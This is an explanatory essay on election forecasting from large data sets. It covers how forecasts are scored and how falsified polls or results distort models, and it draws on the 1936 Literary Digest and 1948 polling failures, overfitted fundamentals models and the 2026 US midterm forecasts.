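# Predicting Election Outcomes from Big Data: The Limits of the Models and the Problem of Manipulated Data

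## What an election forecast is, how it is scored and where its data can be corrupted

An election forecast is a prediction of the result of a vote. Newspapers, universities, polling firms and betting exchanges all publish them. Since the 1930s forecasters have drawn on larger and larger collections of data: mailed ballots, economic statistics, databases of polls, social media posts, the prices of bets and, most recently, answers written by language models. In this field, "big data" means data sets with very many records that are not random samples of voters, so ten million Twitter posts qualify but a poll of 1,000 people picked at random does not. People with an interest in the election, or in a survey fee, have falsified some of these data.

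### What a forecast predicts, and from what

A forecast can name a winner, a share of the vote, a number of seats or a probability, and many give several of these. On August 3, 2026, three months before the US midterm elections, *Election forecast* (2026), from the polling website FiftyPlusOne, gave Democrats an 85% chance of winning the House of Representatives. It put their lead in the national popular vote at 7 points, plus or minus 5, and their seats at 230 out of 435, with a range of 211 to 253. A majority takes 218 seats, so the range includes outcomes in which Democrats fall short.

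Which of two models is better can depend on whether they are scored on the winner or on the vote shares. Evans (2015), in *Evolving approaches to election forecasting*, gives an example in which the real result is 49% to 51%. Model A forecast 51% to 49%, so it had the wrong winner but missed each share by only 2 points. Model B forecast 44% to 56%, so it had the right winner but missed each share by 5 points. Most newspaper readers would prefer B, but A was more useful to anyone who wanted to know how close the race was. In US presidential elections, even an accurate forecast of the national vote may not identify the winner, because the Electoral College, whose votes are allotted by state, picks the president. Mongrain and Stegmaier's *Introduction to Forecasting the 2024 US Elections* collects a dozen forecasts, one of which had Kamala Harris winning 50.7% of the two-party vote but losing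 the presidency with 256 of 538 electoral votes.

Forecasters use a few kinds of data. Polls ask a sample of people how they intend to vote. Pollsters say that a poll measures the state of the race on the day and is not a forecast, so a model has to turn it into one. "Fundamentals" are predictors that do not come from voting polls, such as economic growth, the president's approval rating and how long a party has held office. Social media posts and online searches show what people are talking about, which may not match how they vote. Market prices come from exchanges where people trade contracts on the outcome. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) describes the usual contract, which pays $1 if a candidate wins and nothing otherwise, so a price of 60 cents is read as a 60% chance of winning. Past official results show how each place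 voted before. Many forecasts combine several of these inputs. The 2026 model from FiftyPlusOne, for example, uses polls, fundamentals and experts' ratings of individual races. A forecast can only use data that exist before the vote, so an economic figure that the government publishes in December cannot help predict a November result, even if it would have fitted well.

### Learning from past elections

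A forecasting model is a rule that turns inputs into a predicted outcome. Forecasters get the rule from past cases, called the training data. For elections, each case pairs inputs, such as poll results and the state of the economy, with the official result. *Why Elections Are a Terrible Showcase for Data Science* (Lipstein, 2016) compares learning from past cases to training a program on many labelled pictures of cats and dogs until it can label a new one.

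As a simplified example, suppose that in past elections the governing party's vote was on average 2 points below its final polls. A model fitted to those elections would subtract 2 points from the party's final polls, so if the party polls at 48% this time, the model forecasts 46%. Real models fit many such numbers at once in the same way.

Several things can go wrong even when everybody is honest. The mildest is sampling error, the chance difference between a random sample and the population. If voters split evenly and a pollster questions 1,000 of them at random, about 19 such polls in 20 will put a candidate between 47% and 53%. Quadrupling the sample halves the error, so with 4,000 people the range narrows to roughly 48.5% to 51.5%.

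Selection bias arises when the people in the data differ from the people who vote, and collecting more data from the same source doesn't reduce it. If a website's readers favour a candidate by 60% to 40% in an evenly divided country, a thousand answers from them will give a figure near 60%. A million answers will give almost exactly 60%, which is just as wrong but looks far more certain.

Overfitting is a fault of the rule itself, in which a model is tuned to the accidents of past cases, so that it explains them well and predicts new ones badly. A formula with five adjustable numbers can usually reproduce the results of five past elections exactly, even if its inputs are rainfall and football scores, but it will be no use for predicting the sixth. National elections are few, so forecasters always risk overfitting. Evans notes that when one more election is added to a set, the economic indicator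 that fit best can easily be replaced by the same indicator measured six months earlier.

The defence is an out-of-sample test, which checks a model against results that were not used to build it. A forecaster can fit a model to elections up to 2018, forecast 2020, compare the forecast with the result, then add 2020 to the data and forecast 2022. Ebanks, Katz and King validated their model this way, one election ahead, in *ElectIt*, a forecast of US congressional races that draws on every result since 1946. Publishing the forecast before the vote is a better test. *I Wanted to Predict Elections with Twitter* (Gayo-Avello, 2012) reviewed the early research on predicting elections from Twitter and found that none of the papers had forecast a future election, and that all of them argued after the vote that a prediction would have been possible.

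Forecasters may have adjusted even a forecast that was really made before the election. They read the news and each other's work, and a model that produces a strange number in October is, as Evans puts it, "likely to be revisited rather than released". The only real safeguard is to run the identical model again at the next election, which few people have the patience or incentive to do.

### Scoring a forecast

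The usual measure for vote shares and margins is the average error, or mean absolute error. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, used it to rank pollsters for *Newsweek* after the 2026 midterms. If a poll had the Democrat ahead by 2 points and the Democrat won by 6, the error was 4 points. Stevenson averaged these errors across the close Senate races, ignoring direction so that opposite misses would not cancel out. The best pollster, *New York Times*/Siena, averaged 2.10 points and the worst, Emerson, averaged 7.15.

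In a two-way race, the error on the margin is twice the error on each candidate's share, so Evans's Model A missed by 2 points on share or 4 on margin. An error measure that ignores direction can also hide a pattern. In Stevenson's data, every miss of more than 5 points understated the Democrats, which is more worrying than random misses in both directions.

Root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared miss, so large misses count more than they do in a simple average. Suppose one forecaster misses four races by 2 points each, and another gets three exactly right and misses the fourth by 8. Both miss by an average of 2 points, but the first has an RMSE of 2 and the second has an RMSE of 4.

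Probability forecasts need a different measure, since nobody can observe a probability on election night. The standard measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 98% forecast scores (0.98 − 1)², or 0.0004, if the event occurs and 0.98², or about 0.96, if it does not, which is close to the worst possible score of 1. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

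On the morning of the 2016 US presidential election, *The Huffington Post* gave Hillary Clinton a 98% chance of winning and FiveThirtyEight gave her 72%, according to *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017). Clinton lost, so FiveThirtyEight's score was 0.52, which is bad but far better than *The Huffington Post*'s 0.96.

Forecasters also get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If an event's true chance is q and a forecaster states p, the average score over many such events is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can change only the first term, which is zero only when p equals q. Somebody who rightly thinks a candidate has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 for saying so and about 0.29 for saying 98%. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of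 Probability*, designed the score for rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau with this in mind, and warned that a forecaster who bluffs with zeros and ones is "fooling nobody but himself".

Brier's original formula adds up the squared gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and a 50% forecast scores 0.5. Older scores can therefore look twice as bad as modern ones. Average scores also depend on which races are included. Crane and Strumpf calculated that FiveThirtyEight's forecasts in the last weeks of the 2024 campaign had an average score of 0.053 across 56 state and district contests in the presidential race, but 0.230 across the seven battleground states. Most of the 56 were never in doubt, so they were easy to forecast.

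### A baseline to beat

A Brier score means little without a reference score to compare it with. In Brier's own example, a forecaster made ten forecasts of rain, and it rained on three of those occasions. The forecaster scored 0.19 on the original scale. Someone with no skill who said "30%" every time would have scored 0.42. The Brier skill score, which *How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts* (2024) describes as the Brier score set against a reference, combines the two scores in one number. The usual formula is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the reference score, which gives about 0.55 here. A skill score of 0 means no better than the reference, and 1 means perfect.

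A coin flip is too weak a baseline for judging election forecasts, because incumbents usually win. Gayo-Avello argues that the baseline should be to predict that the incumbent wins, and that a method that cannot clearly beat this is just an overcomplicated version of it. For vote shares, the equivalent baseline is the result of the last election or the average of past results.

A simple baseline can score nearly as well as a detailed model. Fisher (2026), in *US midterms 2026*, points out that Democrats have won the House in every midterm under a Republican president since 1954 except 2002, or nine times out of ten. Someone who knew only this and gave them a 90% chance in 2026 would have scored 0.01 when they won. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, lists the final scores of eight forecasters and markets, including FiftyPlusOne itself.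 Six beat 0.01, led by FiftyPlusOne at 0.0003, while VoteHub (0.012) and Decision Desk HQ (0.026) did slightly worse. Gaps that small in a single election mean little, and the rule partly reflects a long era, up to the early 1990s, when Democrats won the House under presidents of both parties. Still, a rule that used no polls scored within about 0.01 of a model that used thousands.

### Where the data can be corrupted

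Manipulated data are inputs or outcomes that someone has deliberately falsified or distorted. Someone can tamper with the past inputs used to build a model like the one described above, the past outcomes it learns from, or the new inputs it receives at the time of the forecast. The rows below use the toy rule to show the effect of each kind of tampering. In every row, the governing party's honest final polls put it at 48%, and it will actually win 46% of the vote.

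| What someone falsified | Rule fitted to the past | Final polls fed in | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | subtract 2 | 48% | 46% |
| Past polls, raised by 4 points | subtract 6 | 48% | 42% |
| Past official results, raised by 5 points | add 3 | 48% | 51% |
| This year's final polls, raised by 4 points | subtract 2 | 52% | 50% |

If past polls were faked to flatter the governing party, the model learns to discount that party's polls too heavily, and its forecast for the party comes out too low. Genuine past polls can also be skewed because they reached too few of some kind of voter. If that skew is steady, the model learns it and corrects for it, as "subtract 2" did.

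False election results do the most insidious damage because they distort both the forecast and its score. Suppose officials added 5 points to the governing party's total in past elections and do so again this year. A model trained on those results might forecast 51% and match the announced result exactly, while an accurate forecast of 46% would show an error of 5 points. No score based on official figures can reveal that the model has learned to predict the announced result instead of the vote. Accurate results from decades ago, or from midterms with an unusual electorate, can also mislead a model, but they do so because they describe different voters.

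The most recent data are probably the easiest target, since a manipulator has to alter only the last few weeks. Bad inputs can make a forecast wrong even when the forecasting rule is sound, and this also happens without manipulation. In the last three weeks of the 2026 campaign, national polls had Democrats about 9 points ahead in the House vote, but the party was heading for a lead of about 14. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, attributes most of the error to pollsters who reached the right people but guessed wrongly about which of them would vote.

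Honest bias and manipulation need different remedies. To correct for the excess of young city-dwellers in Twitter data, Gayo-Avello proposes working out which groups the users belong to and adjusting for how many of each group vote. Forecasters have to find and remove fake accounts and propaganda, because adjusting a fake account for its age accomplishes nothing. Honest bias can change between elections. Evans recounts that French pollsters understated support for the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen in 2002, corrected for this in 2007 and then overstated it. A manipulator, however, can watch the correction and deliberately work around it.

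Honest bias can be hard to tell from manipulation. According to Evans, a polling firm may consistently overstate one party because of its method or, sometimes, a political choice, and outsiders cannot tell which if the firm keeps its adjustments secret. Market prices can be just as hard to interpret. In autumn 2024 the betting markets rated Donald Trump's chances 5 to 10 points above the leading poll-based models, and critics attributed the gap to either honest skew among the traders or manipulation. On the exchange Kalshi, which supplied Crane and Strumpf with its trading records, 86% of election traders were men and half were under 30. On the rival exchange Polymarket, a single trader with several accounts was building a position, reportedly of more than $30 million. During that time, the economist Rajiv Sethi suggested that someone was pushing the price up on purpose. He withdrew the suggestion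 two weeks later, after the trader's identity and motive became known. Despite the skew among traders, market prices beat the poll-based models on the national race.

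## 1936 to 1948: more than two million ballots and the wrong winner

The *Literary Digest*, an American weekly founded in 1890, made the first well-known forecast from big data. Before each presidential election it mailed out millions of cards asking people how they would vote. The poll grew from five states in 1916 to the whole country in 1924, and to about 18 million cards in 1928, according to Chance, Kerr and Palmer in *Taking the Next Step in Exploring the Literary Digest 1936 Poll*. The Digest named the right winner in all five elections from 1916 to 1932. The poll also sold magazines, because each card came with a subscription form.

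### Ten million cards

In 1936 the Democratic president, Franklin Roosevelt, ran for a second term against Alf Landon, the Republican governor of Kansas. The *Literary Digest* mailed about ten million cards. Most of the names came from telephone directories and car registers, and the rest from sources such as club rosters, voter rolls and mail-order lists (Lusinchi, 2012, *"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*). Almost 2.4 million people, or 24%, sent their cards back. The magazine published the final count on October 31 in *Landon, 1,293,669; Roosevelt, 972,897*, which the website History Matters reprints, and told readers that the figures were "neither weighted, adjusted, nor interpreted".

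The Digest's count gave Landon 54% of the vote and 370 of the 531 electoral votes, with 41% of the vote for Roosevelt and the rest for minor candidates. In the election, Roosevelt won 61% of the vote and every state except Maine and Vermont, which left Landon with 8 electoral votes. Counting only the two main candidates, the Digest gave Roosevelt 42.9%, but he received 62.5%, a miss of 19.6 points. Landon's forecast share on this basis was 57%, the figure many textbooks use. If the cards had come from a random sample of voters, the margin of error would have been less than a tenth of a point.

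Earlier Digest polls had leaned Republican too. Chance and colleagues compared them with the results state by state and found that they overstated the Republican share by an average of 5 points in 1924 and 7 points in 1928, when they overstated it in every state. Republicans won both elections easily, so the polls still picked the right winner. The average error was close to zero in 1932 and 17 points in 1936.

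The editors had noticed part of the problem in 1932, when the cards from Massachusetts and Rhode Island favoured the Republican, Herbert Hoover. They told readers that ballots from Democrats there had "somehow failed to come back in adequate quantity", and rightly expected Roosevelt to carry both states. In 1936 the cards from Massachusetts favoured Landon by more than three to one. This time the editors trusted the cards, and Roosevelt won the state.

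### Gallup's rival forecast

George Gallup, a market researcher who founded a polling organisation in 1935, tried to make his sample resemble the electorate. His staff questioned people by mail and in person. Just before the vote, Time reported that he had Roosevelt winning 40 states. DePaul University's *Forecasting the 1936 Presidential Election*, which draws on a standard statistics textbook, puts his sample at 50,000, while a 1937 account that Lusinchi cites puts it at 125,000. Even the larger figure is about a twentieth the size of the Digest's sample.

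Gallup predicted the winner but gave Roosevelt only 55.7% of the two-party vote, 6.8 points too low. His error was about a third of the Digest's, but chance alone would have caused an error of less than half a point in a random sample of 50,000, so his sample was biased too. He later admitted that it included too few people on low incomes.

Gallup is also famous for predicting the Digest's mistake. According to Time's 1948 article *The Black & White Beans*, he announced in advance that the magazine would wrongly give Landon 56%. The DePaul page adds that he needed only 3,000 people for this. If he polled them by mail from similar lists, the feat is less surprising than it sounds, because a sample of 3,000 drawn in the same biased way as 2.4 million will usually land within 2 points of the same wrong answer.

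Lusinchi doubts that Gallup made any such prediction. HuffPost's *Dr. George Gallup and the Literary Digest Poll* reprints comments in which he quotes Gallup's column of July 12, 1936. The column argued that if the Digest were polling "at the present time", Landon "would be shown in the lead". That claim was about July, and the column's headline called the election the closest in years. Another polling expert disputed Lusinchi's account at length. The column at least shows that Gallup knew, more than three months ahead, which way the Digest's method would lean.

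### Who received a card and who returned it

Gallup blamed the mailing list. During the Depression, people with telephones and cars were better off than average, and better-off voters leaned towards Landon. Other pollsters repeated this explanation, and it appeared in textbooks for generations. Gallup had a commercial interest in it, since he was selling a different way of choosing whom to ask.

The rival explanation is nonresponse bias, in which the people who answer a survey differ from those who ignore it. The statistician Maurice Bryson argued for it in 1976 but had no data. Gallup's organisation had collected some in May 1937, when it added questions for a graduate student, Don Cahalan, to a national survey. Interviewers asked people whom they had voted for, whether they had received a Digest card and whether they had sent it in.

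The political scientist Peverill Squire analysed the survey in 1988 and found that people with a telephone, a car or both had mostly voted for Roosevelt, and that the Digest would have named the right winner if everybody on its list had replied. He still judged the list to be the larger problem, estimating that it accounted for 11 points of the error and nonresponse for 7.

Lusinchi thinks Squire got the proportions wrong because he did not adjust the survey answers. The survey was skewed, because 64% of those who had received a card said they had returned it, when the true rate was 24%. Lusinchi therefore weighted the answers, counting some people more heavily than others, until the sample matched known facts such as the election result and the real return rate. After weighting, Roosevelt had 46% among voters with both a car and a telephone and 73% among those with neither. Wealth clearly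 mattered, but Roosevelt still had 54% among those who owned at least one of the two.

On these figures, 56.6% of the people on the mailing list supported Roosevelt, 5.9 points below his share of the real vote. Only 42.9% of those who replied supported him, and that drop accounts for the other 13.7 points of the poll's error. Of every 100 cards, about 57 went to Roosevelt supporters and 43 to Landon supporters. Nearly a third of the Landon supporters replied, but fewer than a fifth of the Roosevelt supporters did, so about 14 cards came back for Landon and 10 for Roosevelt.

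This estimate is weakest for the people who did not reply, because no independent record shows how they would have voted. Lusinchi adjusted their survey answers by the same factors he had calculated for those who did reply. Without that adjustment, the list would be about 60.6% for Roosevelt and would explain only 2 points of the error instead of 6. Nonresponse is the main cause with or without it. The survey also relied on people's memories of a postcard from months earlier, and on interviewers who chose whom to approach. Lusinchi accepts that the evidence cannot settle the matter.

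Other evidence also suggests, though, that Landon's supporters were more likely to reply. In Chicago, Scranton and Allentown, the Digest sent cards to between a third and all of the registered voters, so owning a telephone or car should have mattered much less there. Only one in five recipients in Chicago replied, and the replies from all three cities still favored Landon. In Cedar Rapids, Iowa, Cahalan telephoned a random sample of the names the Digest had taken from the telephone book. They split 53 to 47 for Landon, close to the city's even vote, but his supporters were twice as likely to have returned the card.

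Landon voters returned their cards at a higher rate than Roosevelt voters in every occupational group, and even among people with neither a car nor a telephone, though some of these groups are tiny. Lusinchi attributes this to anger. Many Landon voters detested the New Deal, Roosevelt's programme of economic reform, and the poll gave them a chance to show it. The Digest's 1936 poll was its worst, yet its overall response rate was 24%, up from 15% in 1932.

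### Could the Digest have corrected it?

The cards also asked how people had voted in 1932. The magazine published the answers, and its article of October 31 quoted a critic at *The Nation* who pointed out that they could be used to make a careful forecast. Sharon Lohr and J. Michael Brick used them for this in 2017, and Chance and colleagues repeated the calculation.

Of the people who returned a card and said they had voted in 1932, 50.7% reported voting for Hoover, who had actually won 39.7%. The correction therefore counts each former Hoover voter as 39.7/50.7, or 0.78, of a person. Former Roosevelt voters were underrepresented, at 48.0% compared with his actual 57.4%, so each counts as 1.2 people. People who had not voted in 1932 get separate weights. These changes move ten states from Landon to Roosevelt, giving him 26 states and 276 electoral votes, 10 more than he needed.

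Roosevelt won 523 electoral votes. The corrected poll still showed the popular vote nearly tied, though he won it by 24 points. Weighting by past vote assumes that the 1932 Roosevelt voters who replied were typical of all 1932 Roosevelt voters. If those who had turned against him were more likely to reply, as Lusinchi's account suggests, weighting by the 1932 vote cannot correct for that.

Other corrections did worse. Chance and colleagues tried subtracting each state's 1932 error from its 1936 figure, much as the toy model in the previous section subtracted 2 points. The corrected figures still showed Landon winning, because the 1932 errors were a poor guide to those of 1936. A formula fitted to earlier Digest polls and results predicted that Roosevelt would win 22 states. An editor in October 1936 could not have known which of these methods would work, although on October 28 *The New York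 Times* published a letter whose writer had re-examined the returns and found Roosevelt ahead.

The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *The Xbox before its time* (2021), thinks that teachers should use the Digest poll as a lesson in adjustment instead of a warning about bad samples. In nearly every modern poll, most of the people contacted don't respond, and many polls have lower response rates than the Digest did, so pollsters have to correct for it. His point is fair, but the best correction of the Digest data still missed Roosevelt's share by about 12 points.

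### 1948: small samples fail too

In 1948 the three pollsters who had beaten the Digest in 1936, Gallup, Elmo Roper and Archibald Crossley, all forecast that the Republican Thomas Dewey would defeat President Harry Truman. Gallup's final figures, in Time's *Situation Wanted*, were 49.5% to 44.5% for Dewey. Roper had Dewey ahead 53% to 38%, according to Random Services' *The 1948 Presidential Election Polls*. Truman won 49.5% to 45.1%.

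That year Gallup had written that an error half as great as the Digest's was "highly improbable" with modern methods, according to The Nation's *Media Misses Mark on Truman's Election*. His own error, 5 points of the two-party vote, was about a quarter of the Digest's, but Roper's was more than half.

One cause was that the pollsters stopped too early. Roper stopped reporting new figures in early September. In the Los Angeles Times' *Ever Since Dewey Won, Political Public Opinion Polls Have Proliferated*, his son Burns later explained that pollsters believed "nothing ever happened after September". Gallup's last figures dated from mid-October. Gallup said afterwards that Truman had won back supporters of Henry Wallace, a third-party candidate, and won many undecided voters.

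The other cause was quota sampling, which Igo (2006) describes in detail in *A Gold Mine and a Tool for Democracy*. Head office told each interviewer how many people of each sex, age group and income level to question, and the interviewer chose them. Interviewers often guessed incomes from clothes, houses and refrigerators. Most were middle-class and reluctant to approach the very poor, so even a correctly filled quota of "poor" respondents could leave out the poorest.

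Pollsters based their quotas on guesses about who would vote. In 21 of Gallup's surveys from 1936 and 1937, women made up 34% of the sample and African Americans 1.9%, though about 10% of the population was Black. In 1948, more working-class and African American voters turned out than the pollsters had allowed for.

Like the Digest's polls, Gallup's had leaned Republican for years before they picked the wrong winner. The figures in The Christian Science Monitor's *The Gallup scorecard* imply that Gallup's final polls understated the Democrat's two-party share by about 7 points in 1936, 3 in 1940 and 2 in 1944. Roosevelt was far enough ahead each time that Gallup still predicted his win.

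Some of the data were also fake, because interviewers who were short of time filled in questionnaires themselves. The pollsters' trade journals discussed "cheater traps" for catching them, and Roper wrote in 1942 that his firm had spent considerable money on the problem over eight years. Igo considers fraud a smaller problem than the pollsters' honest mistakes about whom to question, but it is an early case of people inventing survey answers for pay.

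### Why random sampling followed

Eight days after the election, the Social Science Research Council, an American research body, appointed a committee to investigate. Clients were already cancelling contracts with Gallup. In 1949 the pollsters began to experiment with probability sampling, which selects respondents at random, with a known probability for each person. An interviewer might have to visit homes at a fixed interval on a given block, whoever lived there. This prevents the interviewer's preferences from influencing who is selected. It also lets pollsters calculate the margin of error, which they cannot do for a quota sample because nobody knows how likely an interviewer was to stop any particular person.

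Random selection could not have made up for Roper's decision to stop polling early, and it does not make people answer. Igo quotes one of Roper's interviewers in New York, who found locked front doors, doormen who threw her out and nobody at home at the chosen address. She asked who could blame an interviewer for trying the neighbours instead. Such substitutions bring back some of the bias that random selection was meant to remove.

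Pollsters now had good reason not to rely on sample size, since 50,000 or 125,000 answers had produced a better forecast than 2.4 million. But nobody in 1948 could have calculated whether the Digest's cards were more informative than a random poll of 1,000 people, or even of ten. A formula for the value of a large biased sample appeared only after the 2016 election.

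## 1978 to 2015: formulas fitted to a handful of elections, and overfitting

The *Literary Digest* had asked millions of people how they would vote, but from the late 1970s a small group of academics tried to forecast elections without asking voters. Ray Fair, an economist at Yale, published an equation in 1978 that tied the presidential vote to economic growth in the election year. He was still forecasting 48 years later, in *Explaining and Predicting the Two-Party Mid-Term House Vote Share* (2026). Political scientists followed with their own equations. Most of these fundamentals models assume that voters keep the party in the White House if things are going well and throw it out if they are not.

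### One equation, worked by hand

Alan Abramowitz, a political scientist at Emory University, has published forecasts from his "time for change" model since 1988. The 2016 version was:

V = 47.3 + 0.108 × A + 0.543 × G + 4.313 × T

V is the share of the two-party vote that goes to the president's party. A is the president's net approval (the percentage who approve minus the percentage who disapprove) in Gallup's final June poll. G is the annualised growth of GDP in the second quarter of the election year. T is 1 if the president is running and the party has held the White House for only one term, and 0 otherwise. The four numbers in the formula are the ones that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between the formula and past results. For 2016, those were the results of the 17 elections from 1948 to 2012.

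Barack Obama's net approval in June 2016 was 6 points, which adds 0.65. Growth was 1.2% on the first official estimate, which adds another 0.65. Obama could not run again, so T was 0. The forecast for Hillary Clinton was therefore 48.6%, leaving 51.4% for Donald Trump. Clinton won 51.1%, so the forecast was 2.5 points too low and had the wrong winner of the popular vote, though Trump won the presidency. Abramowitz said at the time that he doubted his own forecast because he thought Trump was too unusual a candidate.

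T has more influence than anything else in the formula and is worth as much as 8 points of GDP growth. It is based on eight elections in which a president sought a second term for a party that had held office for only one. The president won seven of them, and Jimmy Carter lost in 1980.

The growth term caused a problem in 2020. Because of the pandemic, GDP shrank at an annualised rate of 32.9% in the second quarter, on the first estimate, a far larger fall than before any of the 17 elections. Multiplied by 0.543, that takes 17.9 points off the president's vote. With Trump's net approval at about −19, the 2016 equation would have given him 31.7%, but he got 47.7%. Abramowitz anticipated the problem and published a version for 2020 without GDP. That was sensible, but it means the 2020 result did not test the 2016 equation.

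### The record

In 2000, seven published academic models forecast that Al Gore, the sitting vice-president, would take between about 53% and 60% of the two-party vote. He took 50.3% and lost the Electoral College to George W. Bush. Linzer (2014) writes in *The Future of Election Forecasting* that the models completely missed Bush's victory. This is slightly harsh, since Gore won more votes, but all seven models overestimated his share, by 2.5 to 10 points.

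The models did somewhat better in 2008, when Obama won comfortably. For 2012, Linzer cites a list of twelve models, seven of which forecast Obama's re-election. Two of the other five gave him a 10% or 11% chance, and the 10% forecast had a Brier score of 0.81. Nine of the twelve forecast only the national vote, and none had a way to correct its forecast as the election approached.

### Nine temperatures and ten elections

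In Mind Matters' *Election Models*, the economist Gary Smith illustrates why equations that fit past elections so well do so badly on new ones. After the 2016 election, he told his students that he had a model that perfectly reproduced the popular vote in the last ten presidential elections, including Clinton's 51.11%. It used the high temperature on election day in nine small places, including Broken Bow, Nebraska, and Caribou, Maine. He had picked the places because they were in small states and he liked their names.

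Some students began inventing theories about how weather might sway voters. Smith then showed them a second model, built from nine columns of random numbers, which also fitted all ten elections perfectly.

A straight line can always pass through two points, so a formula with one variable and a constant can reproduce any two elections. With a second variable, it can reproduce three. A formula with nine variables and a constant has ten adjustable numbers, enough to match ten elections exactly whatever the variables are, as long as none of them duplicates the others. The perfect fit is guaranteed before anybody looks at the data, so it isn't evidence that the formula can predict elections.

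Smith then ran the weather model on the ten elections before 1980. Its estimate of Franklin Roosevelt's share of the 1940 vote was minus 11%, while his actual share was 55%.

A model with few variables can still overfit if the modeller searches for them among many candidates. Smith took the daily high and low temperatures in 25 cities, which made 50 variables, and had a computer try all 2,118,760 ways of choosing five. The best set had a correlation of 0.94 with the results from 1980 to 2016, but it too did terribly on 1940 to 1976. This kind of search is called data mining, and it is harder to spot than the nine-variable trick because a reader sees only the five chosen variables, not the two million other combinations the computer tried.

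Smith thinks well-known forecasters make the same mistakes. The historian Allan Lichtman asks 13 true-or-false questions, or "keys", some of them subjective, such as whether the administration has made major changes in national policy. Smith says Lichtman uses the 13 keys to explain eight elections. The 1981 version had 12 keys, and Lichtman has since dropped one, added two and rewritten another. Lichtman forecast a Trump win in 2016 and got credit for it, although Smith objects that the keys were supposed to predict the popular vote, which Clinton won. Lichtman maintains that by then he was forecasting who would become president. In 2024 he forecast a win for Kamala Harris, who lost both the popular vote and the presidency.

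Helmut Norpoth, a political scientist at Stony Brook University, predicts presidential elections using results from the primaries, the contests in which parties choose their candidates. His formula counts all the primaries for elections before 1952, only New Hampshire's from 1952 to 2004, and New Hampshire's and South Carolina's after that. In 2020 he gave Trump a 91% to 95% chance of re-election and predicted he would win 362 electoral votes, but Trump lost with 232.

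### Too few elections to choose between formulas

The time for change model is not overfitted in Smith's crude sense, because it fits four adjustable numbers to 17 elections. But someone still had to choose GDP as the measure of the economy, the second quarter as the period to measure, and June as the month for the approval rating.

Linzer's argument is about these choices. Forecasters generally agree that a president's party does better when the economy is improving, but they have to decide whether "improving" means rising GDP, rising household income or falling unemployment. Political theory is rarely specific enough to settle that, and there are too few elections to settle it by testing. Suppose a forecaster considers five economic indicators, each measured in any of four quarters, and three ways of measuring approval. That makes 60 reasonable formulas and 17 election results to judge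 them by. Several will fit about equally well but can give very different predictions for the next election. Linzer concludes that the greatest obstacle to better forecasts is "not a lack of theory; it is a lack of data". He estimates that it would take another 50 years to accumulate enough elections.

The shortage of elections also affects how confident a forecast should be. With Benjamin Lauderdale, Linzer suggested in 2013 that probabilities as low as the 10% for Obama badly understated the uncertainty. In their 2015 paper in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, they wrote that forecasters generally treated the fitted numbers as exact, although a few different elections would have changed them, and assumed that the chosen formula was the right one. Most also ignored the difference between winning the popular vote and winning the Electoral College. After allowing for all this, Lauderdale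 and Linzer estimated that a 95% interval should run about 7 points either side of the forecast for the national vote and about 10 points either side for a state.

A wider interval can change a probability a lot. If a model puts the president's party at 47% with a typical error of 2.3 points, the party has about a 10% chance of passing 50%. An interval of plus or minus 7 points implies a typical error of about 3.5 points, which raises the chance to about 20%. Around Abramowitz's 2016 forecast of 48.6%, that interval runs from 41.6% to 55.6%. The president's party has landed inside that range in every presidential election since 1988, so a forecast with a realistic interval rules out very little.

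### Theory-chosen variables and the 2026 midterms

One reply to Smith is that serious modellers choose their variables from theory rather than searching the data for them. Tien and Lewis-Beck (2026), in *Political Economy Forecasts*, make this case for a model they have used in various versions since 2010. It starts from presidential approval, income growth and how long the president's party has been in office, which is close to Abramowitz's list. Choosing variables from theory does protect against the Broken Bow problem, but it doesn't answer Linzer's complaint that theory allows too many formulas.

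The midterms of November 2026 were a good test because *PS: Political Science & Politics*, a journal of the American Political Science Association, published a special issue of forecasts for them. The editors, Kenny and Leiter (2026), warned in *Introduction to Forecasting the 2026 US Midterm Elections Special Issue at PS* that polarisation and the redrawing of many districts made the year unusually hard to forecast. Scott (2026) summarised the forecasts on October 15 in *Forecasting the 2026 US Midterms*. All 12 House forecasts had the Democrats winning, while most of the forecasters expected the Republicans to hold the Senate narrowly.

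Several of the models used no polls of how people would vote. Quinn, Brush and Smith (2026), in *Updating the Fundamentals*, revived a 1984 formula by Michael Lewis-Beck and Tom Rice that relates seat losses to the economy and the president's approval. Gallup had ended its 88-year approval series in 2025, so they replaced it with one made from RealClearPolitics averages, which tracks the old series closely.

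Whiteley's *Forecasting the US Midterm Congressional Elections Without Poll Data* (2026) left out approval ratings too, and got more cases by going back to the Civil War. Quinlan and Lewis-Beck's *Demslide or republican resilience?* (2026) relied on long-term patterns in the parties' performance. *Democrats are still likely to flip the House, but it's close*, a Substack post from July, included a fundamentals forecast.

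By December 4 the Democrats had 260 House seats, with two races uncalled (Lee 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). That is a gain of 46, since Curran's *Democrats Secure Largest House Majority of 21st Century* counted 258 seats as a gain of 44. They also gained nine Senate seats for a 56–44 majority, according to Stevenson.

| Forecast | Democratic gain, House | Democratic gain, Senate |
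|---|---|---|
| Tien and Lewis-Beck | 17 to 33 | 6 to 7 |
| Whiteley | about 23 (237 seats) | none (47 seats) |
| Quinn and colleagues | about 42 | 9 |
| July Substack post | 46 | not given |
| Quinlan and Lewis-Beck | 78% chance of a majority | 66% chance of a majority |
| **Result** | **46, two races uncalled** | **9** |

Quinn and colleagues came very close in both chambers, and the Substack forecast was almost exactly right. Its author doubted it, calling it "wildly out of line with other predictions", and chose a headline about a close race. Both forecasts were more accurate than the national polls, which underestimated the Democrats by about 5 points. Quinlan and Lewis-Beck were right about both chambers, including the Senate, which most of their colleagues got wrong. But they expected a limited gain, not a landslide, and their 78% probability for the House scores 0.048, worse than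 the 0.01 for a forecast based only on the fact that the president's party nearly always loses it.

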